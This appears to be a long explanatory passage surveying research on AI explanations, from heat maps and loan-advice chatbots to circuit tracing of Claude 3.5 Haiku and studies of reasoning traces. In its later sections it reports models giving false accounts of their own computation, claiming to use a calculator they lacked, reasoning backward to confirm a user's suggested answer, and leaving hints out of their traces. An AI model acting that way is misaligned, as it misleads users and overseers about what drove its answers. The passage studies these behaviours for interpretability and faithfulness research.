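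Some participants guessed alone, and others saw the model's prediction with or without a heat map. Two groups saw faulty maps. One group's maps came from a second model, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photos whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so the maps often highlighted the wall behind the face. The other group's maps were random blobs near the edge of the photo. The predictions always came from the same good model, so only the explanation differed between these groups.

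| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own heat map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and a heat map from the faulty model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random heat map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat", a cartoon robot | 8.0 |
| Prediction as a range of ages | 8.0 |

The prediction clearly helped. The heat maps ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them, and between each of them and the prediction alone, were small and not statistically significant. A picture of a robot and the remark that Pat isn't perfect worked as well as the real heat map.

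Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses came to the model's prediction. No heat map significantly changed that closeness, even when the prediction was poor. Some participants noticed the faulty maps, and one called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another wrote that the model was bad at recognizing faces but that the ages it gave sounded mostly right. People rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the real ones 5.37.

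The result for accuracy is fairly reliable, because the trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year. The result for trust is less precise. The data are compatible with real maps moving guesses about one year closer to the prediction, and with random maps moving them about a year and a half further away. Ignoring a nonsensical map also did no harm in the trial, because the prediction beside it came from a good model. Outside the laboratory, a map that highlights the wall would usually mean that the model is faulty.

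Participants looked at the highlighted wrinkles, but this didn't improve their guesses. Knowing that a model relied on the eyes does not help anyone judge whether 43 is the right age. A general rule that people could apply themselves worked better. Chu and colleagues went through 200 heat maps by hand and told one group that the eyes and lines on the face mattered most, followed by the mouth and nose. This group saw no predictions, but its guesses improved by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw only the prediction.

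Heat maps can also help people find a flaw visible on the screen. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched two AI agents play the video game Breakout. One agent had learned to rely on dots in the picture that gave away the right move. From the plain video, 67.7% of the students thought this agent was watching the ball. With heat maps, 67.7% named the dots, and students generally changed their minds about which agent had the sounder strategy. This was a small survey about a flaw the researchers had planted, but it shows that heat maps can help people tell what an agent is looking at. The people guessing ages had a different question, which was whether the AI was right.

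### What readers add to an explanation

A person can understand everything in an explanation and still draw a false conclusion from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested both how well people understood explanations and whether they drew false conclusions from them. The 200 participants were from the United Kingdom, and 79% knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were simple enough for the explanations to be perfectly faithful, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

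Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall;
- a map of how the prediction changes when two of the measurements vary;
- a counterfactual in words;
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each one, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could tell from the explanation whether the first statement was true or false, but not the second, although it sounded relevant.

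| Explanation | Right about what it contained | Recognized what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(Figures marked "about" are calculated from Xuan and colleagues' regression results.) Random guessing among three answers would be correct 33% of the time. For three of the four explanations, people did worse than that on the second statement, so something drew them toward a wrong answer.

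One bar chart ranked glucose first, and participants had to judge whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The bars show how much a measurement matters but not in which direction, so the right answer was that they couldn't tell from the chart. About four in five people answered true or false anyway. Many who saw the map thought the two measurements it displayed were the most influential, although Xuan and colleagues had picked them at random from those the model used.

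Xuan and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people see a measurement affect the prediction and assume it is the most important one. They also point to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand something much better than they do. Miller's account of conversation suggests another reason, which is that people take a chart showing only two measurements to mean that these two matter most. A chart that is easy to read also gives them no reason to ask what is missing. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand and short on detail, which may have made them more careful.

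People who drew an unjustified conclusion from the bar chart were more confident than those who realized the chart couldn't give them an answer. Participants who scored well on statements about the chart's contents scored no better on statements about what could be concluded from it.

The claim that the easiest explanations mislead most rests mainly on the comparison with counterfactuals. Participants did not do significantly worse on the second statement with the bar chart or the map than with the model itself. Each explanation also came with only one such statement, so different wording might change the ranking. The result for counterfactuals also matters for credit decisions, because the EU court suggested this form of explanation and many researchers recommend it for customers, yet only about half of the participants correctly judged what a counterfactual showed.

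In these experiments the case stays the same while people study it, but an agent that plays a game faces a new situation at every step, so an explanation of one move may be out of date by the next. People who want to follow the agent have to learn how it chooses. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested this with 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. One group saw heat maps of what influenced the agent, and a second saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from its possible moves. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

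The researchers scored how accurately each person understood the way the agent worked. People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars made a significant difference when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who had not. The same comparison for heat maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The bars come closer to explaining why the agent chose one move over another, because they show the options side by side. A heat map shows where the agent's attention was but not the gain it predicted. Participants only watched the game, so their scores measure understanding, not whether the agent's help would have improved their decisions.

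### Feature scores in plain words

People who can't read a chart may still understand an explanation in words. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) propose using large language models to turn technical explanations into plain language for the public.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes such a system in use, which flags possible money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. Fraud analysts first received charts of SHAP values and found them slow to read. One entry was the label "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" with the value +0.34. A language model turned this into "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline", and analysts reported that they could judge more quickly whether an alert deserved a closer look. Lay people seem to like such text even more than these experts do. In a survey for *ContextualSHAP*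 (2025), lay users found SHAP charts easier to understand when a language model added text that fitted the context. For experts, this text was hardly better than generic text.

A language model can rewrite feature scores as text without leaving out many important factors. In the medical system *NEURON* (2026), the factors mentioned in the text accounted for 94% of the total SHAP attribution. This figure doesn't show whether the text interprets those factors correctly. In fraud detection, for example, a model might add that a spike in inflows "suggests the account is passing on stolen money", which the score alone doesn't support.

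*Detection, Attribution, Narration* also cites a study by Cedro and Martens in which more than 90% of non-experts found texts based on SHAP values convincing. But a convincing text does harm when the prediction is wrong. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) calls such texts "trust heuristics" rather than decision aids, meaning people use them as a quick reason to trust the system. It also cites research in which people decided less accurately with feature attributions than with the raw data alone.

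### A loan assistant that answers questions

A conversation might avoid some of these problems, because people could ask about what they don't understand. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people. Each participant judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on eleven facts about each, such as income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

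One group received only the advice. A second group had a dashboard with a tab for each type of explanation, and a third had a chat assistant with fixed menus. A fourth group used the same chat, but it steered them toward the three facts that they had named as most important to their first decision. The fifth group could type any question to an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-4, which is old by now. All the groups except the first had access to the same five methods:

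| Question | Method | What the participant received |
|---|---|---|
| How does this fact affect creditworthiness in general? | Partial dependence plot | A chart of predictions as the fact varies |
| Which facts mattered most for this prediction? | SHAP | A chart ranking the facts |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the prediction? | Counterfactual | A sentence |
| What if the applicant's details were different? | What-if tool | A new prediction |
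| Which steps led to the prediction? | Decision tree | A diagram of the steps |

He and colleagues expected the chat assistant to improve understanding, increase trust and help people see when to rely on the AI. They recorded how often people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. People who often gave up a correct answer for wrong advice were relying on the AI too much.

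| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

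Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses nearly canceled out, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many correct decisions they made. When the advice was wrong, people who received only the advice kept their own correct answer more than half the time. Those who could chat with GPT-4 kept theirs in about one case out of nine, significantly less often than even the dashboard group. No group reached an average of 70% correct, the score a person would have got by accepting all the advice without reading any explanation.

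In their summary, He and colleagues credit the chat with better understanding, but in their tests they found no significant difference between the chats with menus and the dashboard. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other explanation groups on the one objective measure of understanding, which compared the three facts people said they had relied on with the facts SHAP ranked highest. Someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it can also score low on this measure, but that seems unlikely for the GPT-4 group, which agreed with the AI's advice 89% of the time. These participants apparently adopted its answers without learning what the answers depended on.

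The effect on trust was limited. People with the dashboard or a menu-based chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice, but the chat did no better than the dashboard. Ratings of the AI's reliability and of trust in general did not differ significantly.

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people the illusion of understanding the AI, and that fluent conversation strengthened this illusion. They added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study, so this result needs to be replicated. A newer language model would probably describe the scores more accurately, but an accurate description of the scores behind wrong advice can still persuade people to follow that advice.

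### Explaining the recommendation instead of the model

The participants in the loan study had many ways to ask how the model worked. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue that most users have a different question, "Why does this make sense?" They propose "Explanatory AI", which would use generative models to explain a recommendation in terms of the user's field and adjust the explanation to their knowledge and language.

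Meske and colleagues interviewed six home-care nurses and nursing staff in Germany and six AI experts. According to one note from the nursing interviews, systems should "talk like a human being, not like a manual". According to another, users often read only the first sentence of a long text. The researchers then drew examples of such systems. In one, a medication checker warns that two drugs together increase the risk of bleeding, explains how they interact and shows the patient's latest blood-clotting value. They did not test these designs with users.

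The loan experiment is a reason for caution because the most flexible and human-like assistant led to the most overreliance. Meske and colleagues themselves warn that clear explanations can make people trust a system too much, even when the explanations are accurate. They want a system to withhold statements it cannot verify and to prompt users to check important claims against reliable sources.

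Their proposal has one advantage over the loan assistant: a nurse can look up whether two drugs interact, whereas participants could not learn from a SHAP ranking whether an applicant would repay. However, the drug interaction may be real without being the reason the system raised the alarm. Meske and colleagues allow an explanation to omit minor factors but not to state reasons that its source doesn't support. A designer who follows this rule still has to find out what the system relied on, so the problem of faithfulness remains.

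### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offers an account of why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. People choose whether to engage with an explanation, and they weigh the effort against what they stand to gain. In a simplified version of this idea, checking the AI's advice is worthwhile if

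q × d × V > c,

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that checking will correct the error, V the value of a right answer and c the cost of checking.

Suppose the advice is wrong 30% of the time, checking corrects half of the errors, and a right answer earns 10 cents (the numbers are invented). Checking is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 cents on average. An online worker who takes two minutes per check would earn 45 cents an hour from checking, so it makes sense to accept the advice. Now suppose an explanation lets the worker correct every error in five seconds. Checking is then worth 3 cents, or more than $21 an hour. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes errors easier to find.

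Vasconcelos tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. In some of these conditions, people who received explanations accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. Mazes suit this kind of help because when an explanation marks a route, anyone can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze.

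A marked route helps because the person can check it against the maze, even though it contains no information about the AI's internals. The heat maps in the age experiment didn't allow such a check, since highlighting wrinkles in a photo leaves the age of the person pictured as uncertain as before. The explanation "Rain is forecast for this afternoon" is more like the marked route, because the phone's owner can check the forecast. But some decisions can't be checked quickly. No explanation can show within seconds that a loan applicant will repay, so the kind of explanation that helps with a maze may not help with a lending decision.

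### Satisfaction and placebic explanations

Asking participants only for their opinions would have missed much of this. They gave the random heat maps fairly good ratings, and those who used the chat had no easy way to notice how often they had given up a correct answer because of it.

Placebic explanations, which have no usable content, illustrate the problem. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the favor was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason.

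Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared placebic and informative explanations in a chess lesson. Online workers practiced on up to ten puzzles, then took a five-puzzle test without help. The puzzles taught two tactics, including the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. During practice, the program corrected wrong moves. One group received no explanation, and a second received placebic ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added no information because the program had just recommended the move. A third received explanations they could reuse, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

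The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so a person who needed two moves and 30 seconds scored 0.129.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In the test, people who had received informative explanations did significantly better than those who had received placebic ones. But the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the program, or in how well they thought the program explained things, so a survey alone would not have shown that the informative explanations worked better.

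The study was small, with about 30 people per group in the survey, so it could have missed real differences in satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues also excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes. The informative explanations did not do significantly better than no explanation. The placebic ones did not make people more satisfied than no explanation either, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to. They think the messages may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

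The effects of placebic explanations also varied across earlier experiments. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), they increased trust in a system that recommends healthy food as much as real explanations did. In another study, they increased trust only when people believed a human had written them. In a third, they made human content moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

Ratings can fail because readers can easily judge whether a text is clear and sounds relevant, but not whether it leaves out an important fact. A chess beginner who has never heard of forks can't tell that "the most advantageous" move is an empty phrase. Even when explanations are useful, people may not prefer the one that helps them most. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people used heat maps to guess what an image model had recognized. They were right 89.7% of the time with the new method and 91.7% with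 an older one, Grad-CAM, but they chose the new method's maps as the clearest in 60.1% of side-by-side trials. The preference did little harm because the accuracy gap was small, but it would have been a poor guide to which map helped more.

The same caution applies to evidence against contrastive explanations. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios such as a refused loan or a movie recommendation. Contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or most understandable overall, and ratings varied with the person and the situation. These results count against relying on Miller's findings to choose explanations users will like, but they don't show which style would help people notice a mistake.

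Researchers' goals can add to the problem. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes that many studies assume explanations should increase trust. By that standard, the GPT-4 loan assistant would look like a success if people liked it. But an explanation that reveals a flaw should make people trust the system less, so experiments need to include cases where the AI is wrong and report those results separately. Faulty or placebic (empty) explanations are a useful comparison because a good explanation should do better than they do. The chess study also tests people after the explanations stop, to see whether they learned anything they can use on their own.

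Most researchers decide to offer an explanation and choose its content before they involve users. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) reviewed 53 publications that involved people in research on explanations. In 84.9% of them, participants evaluated an explanation that the researchers had already designed. Only 28.3% studied people's needs or circumstances first, and 17% did both.

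## A language model adding two numbers: what it computes and what it says it did

The loan assistant answered questions about another model's predictions. People can also ask a chatbot to explain its own answers, and they usually get a clear, plain reply. Adding two small numbers is a good test of such replies, because anyone can work out the sum and researchers have traced how one model calculates it.

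In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company had released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. The model answered 95. Asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found a different one inside the model.

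The model works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately. One path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model was trained. It learned to add by having its weights adjusted until its answers came out right. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which describe the school method, and nothing in training makes its explanation match its calculation.

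### How researchers trace the computation

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind this finding. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through many layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and layers of artificial neurons process the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little.

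The researchers therefore build a replacement model, in which "features" replace the neurons. They train these features, 30 million for Haiku, to reproduce the neuron layers' outputs while keeping as few features active as possible. About 235 are active for each token. A researcher can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For addition, the team also checked the features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found, for example, that one feature responds whenever the numbers end in 6 and 9.

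The features only roughly reproduce the original model. To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine the tokens it draws information from. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, but may compute it differently.

Next they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with arrows for their influence on each other and on the output. The arrow from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

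A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, "ends in 6" contributes 0.8 and "ends in 9" contributes 0.7 (the numbers are invented). Neither is enough alone, but together they activate a feature for "6 + 9", which works like an entry in a memorized addition table.

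The adding-up rule also explains why the model needs such a table. A feature that read both numbers directly and responded to every sum of 5 would have to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The wrong sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same first and second numbers in different pairs, so the feature's combined input from the two wrong sums equals its combined input from the two right ones. If both right sums pass the threshold, at least one wrong sum must pass it too. The model needs an intermediate step to avoid this error.

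A full graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, and the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the model's behavior. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

So far, the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in that model by setting them to the negative of their normal values. They choose the labels before they see the results.

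| Suppressed features | Model's answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| "6 + 9" | Spread over a range of about 5 |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits of these answers. The answer 98 is consistent with the model adding 9 to 9 and keeping the tens digit, but by the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92. The tests better support the claim that the paths are separate. Suppressing a last digit left the estimate of the size mostly intact, and suppressing the rough sizes did not affect the last-digit path.

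In another test, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 in a citation from the journal *Polymer*. The "6 + 9" feature was active here too, since the year before the journal's founding was 1959 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence for the label, because it led to a correct prediction about a text that doesn't look like arithmetic.

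### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, their graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Copying the attention patterns leaves the graph unable to explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the B in the question, but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. The graph also contains error terms, which influence the output but which nobody can interpret. In a request for malware written in scrambled letters, error terms made up almost everything the graph showed for the scrambled words.

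The replacement model can also work differently from the original. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to their own work in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a small language model into simple parts and drew attribution graphs of how these parts influence each other. They argue that these graphs are not computational graphs, because nobody can calculate the model's output from them without the model itself. An arrow shows how strongly one part influenced another on a given input, but not the rule that connects them.

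The strengths of their arrows can also be wrong, because they come from gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change. If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a tiny change makes almost no difference, but removing the part that directed the head there might change the answer.

Anthropic's graphs are built differently but have a similar limit. Their attention patterns and error terms are specific to a single prompt, so the graph for 36 + 59 can't be applied to other sums. It still supports a claim about which steps mattered for this sum, which is much more than the model's own reply provides.

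### Checking an answer and finding its cause

A user who asks "How did you get 95?" may want a reason to believe the answer, or may want to know what happened inside the model. The school method is a good reply to the first question because anyone can follow the steps and check the result. If the model had answered 85, following them would show that the carried 1 was missing. But the school method is a false account of what happened inside the model.

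The attribution graph describes the process more accurately, but it doesn't help a user check the sum. Someone who learns that the model arrived at "near 92" and "ends in 5" still has no reason to accept the 92. The graph is more useful to a developer looking for the source of errors. A fault in the size path might produce 85 or 105, and a fault in the last-digit path might produce 94.

For most users, a justification they can check is enough. Like the marked route through Vasconcelos's mazes, it is useful however it was produced. It becomes a problem when people mistake it for a report of what caused the answer. The school method works for numbers of any length, so a user who believes that the model carries digits may trust it to add two 30-digit numbers, but the model's rough estimates and table of single digits might not handle numbers that long. A chatbot could avoid this by replying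 "You can check it like this" and giving the same steps, without claiming to have followed them. A justification is also not enough when the question is about the system's conduct, as in CK's dispute over the phone contract.

A model's explanation of itself can also be right. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and had Haiku suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that she probably had preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain that word, but the graph showed features for preeclampsia leading to the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. The stated reason was therefore a cause of the answer, although it read no more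 convincingly than the account of carrying the 1.

### Hints that reasoning traces omit

A reasoning trace is more likely to be faithful than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because the model writes the trace first and can use it to reach the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that traces are only sometimes faithful. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 for a problem, the graph showed that it really did work from the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have.

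In a third case, the user suggested that the final answer to the cosine problem was 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. Its written reasoning looked like a calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to arrive at the new one.

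Tracing every such case would take too long, so larger experiments use hints. Researchers ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether it acknowledges the hint in its written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier study of this kind by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

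Young tested 12 models whose weights are public on 498 multiple-choice questions, and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. Another language model judged whether each trace relied on the hint openly. The traces did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not clearly better. The type of hint also made a difference:

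| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to disclose that they had agreed with an expert or with their own supposed earlier answer. These influences are also the most likely in ordinary use, since people often tell a chatbot what they or their doctor already think.

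The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more generous and that the model may have changed. A second method, which first searched the traces for telltale phrases, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Phrase matching counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention an opinion and then present the conclusion as independent of it. Some models may also have switched answers by chance, which would make their traces look less faithful than they were.

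Many users see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the traces and the visible answers from the same experiment for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and almost never only in the answer. GPT-OSS-120B's answers never contained them, although 93% of its traces did. This method is crude, since words such as "source" or "pattern" can appear for other reasons and it can miss paraphrases. But the gap is large enough to show that the visible answer is a much poorer record than the trace of what influenced the model.

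Knowing that a trace omits a hint doesn't explain how the hint affected the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines whether the hint causes one illogical step that the model would otherwise have rejected or slightly biases many sentences, and whether it acts early or late. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers restart the model from different points in its reasoning and compare the answers it reaches.

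*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reasoning trace with the circuits behind it. Analyzing every token would take too much computation, so the paper's program selects a few in each sentence where the model was uncertain and a different choice would have changed the sentence or what followed. It then finds a small circuit for each sentence and builds two diagrams of the whole argument, one from the circuits and one from the model's internal representation of the sentences. The more the diagrams differ, the more likely the program is to label the trace unfaithful.

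On four datasets, the method beat the detectors it was compared with. However, the labels marking traces as unfaithful are based on signs that people can observe, not on a known record of the computation, so the result measures agreement with those labels. The method also outputs a single score, which could warn a user that a trace is suspect but not show what the trace left out.

### Putting model internals into words

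An everyday user would need a circuit's contents described in plain language. Labeling one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. For each feature, the model read five texts that activate the feature and the words the feature makes more or less likely, then wrote a short description. It then sorted the descriptions into named groups, such as "Texas", and dropped irrelevant ones. This cost about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

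Patel and colleagues compared the result with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions. In the other, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activate the group.

| Groups made by | Found the feature | Found the texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
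| Random sorting | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups did at least as well as the human ones, but the first test favors the automatic groups because GPT-5 mini grouped features with similar descriptions, and the test gives higher scores to groups whose descriptions are similar. People may have grouped features by their role in the computation, which a list of descriptions doesn't show. Neither test measures whether the groups explain the model's answer.

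Patel and colleagues came closer to that in a further experiment with 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a model can answer by first identifying Texas. In 97 of them, the program found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and strengthening it made the answer more likely. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about, so a program like this would probably have missed how Haiku adds 36 and 59.

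To show that such a description is faithful, researchers need to establish that it names the right components and that its words describe them correctly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use a test for the components. They keep the selected ones as they are, replace all the others with their values from a different input, and measure how far the model still prefers the original answer to the alternative. If D is the strength of this preference, the score is

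(D with the selected components − D with none) / (D with all − D with none).

Suppose D is 5 with all the components, −3 with none and 3 with the selected ones. All the components together raise D by 8, and the selected ones raise it by 6, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75. The score can go above 1 because D has no upper limit. An average over selections of different sizes can hide poor scores for some of them.

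A researcher could find the right components and label them wrongly, so a high score doesn't show that the labels are right. Researchers also need to use the labels to make a prediction that could turn out false. If a group of features stands for Texas, replacing it with the features for California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues made this replacement in Haiku, and the model answered Sacramento.

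The same standard applies to Haiku's explanation of how it added the numbers. If the model had carried a 1, some part of it should represent that 1, and suppressing that part should change its answer from 95 to 85.

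## Chatbots that display their reasoning: what readers take from it

Chatbot users may see a few lines of text, often labeled "thinking", that appear above the answer or open with a click, but almost none will ever see an attribution graph. In the most widely used chatbots, the "thinking" text is usually a summary of the model's reasoning trace, though it looks like the trace itself.

### What appears on the screen

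Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build apps on Claude, includes a small example. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model answers 21. Above the answer is a short text:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A second model writes this displayed text by summarizing the reasoning trace, and no setting returns the trace itself. On the newest Claude models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. With several of these models, Anthropic may also refuse requests for the model to include its internal reasoning in the answer.

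Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, describes a similar arrangement, in which "thought summaries" condense the model's raw thoughts. OpenAI lets developers choose a concise or a detailed summary, according to its technical reference, as quoted in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT users can choose how much GPT-6 thinks, and that the answer may begin before the thinking has ended.

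Companies used to show more of their models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Google made the same change with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers who had used the traces to debug their apps complained. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes Google product manager Logan Kilpatrick as saying that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. Hiding the raw traces also benefits companies commercially, because competitors could use them to train cheaper copies of a model.

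DeepSeek-R1, an open model, shows its whole reasoning trace, but few people would want to read it. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told VentureBeat that the model wrote 30 pages to solve a simple planning problem. He expects summaries of the trace to be easier to understand, but asks how well they reflect what the model did.

A reasoning trace can omit what influenced the answer, and a summary of it can omit more. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "The user's doctor suspects migraine, so I'll go with that", and the summary reads "The symptoms fit migraine best". The user would see a medical argument and not learn that the model had deferred to the doctor.

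### Noticing faults in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice faults in displayed reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a situation. An AI model judged whether the behavior in it was morally acceptable and gave its reasoning. Some participants read sound reasoning, and others read a version to which the researchers had added one fault.

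Imagine a picture of a shop worker carrying bread out of the back door, with a text explaining that the owner lets staff take unsold food. Leaving out the owner's permission would be an omission. Mentioning the permission and then calling the worker a thief would be a contradiction, and inventing a sign that forbids taking food would be a fabrication.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the judgment (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
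|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
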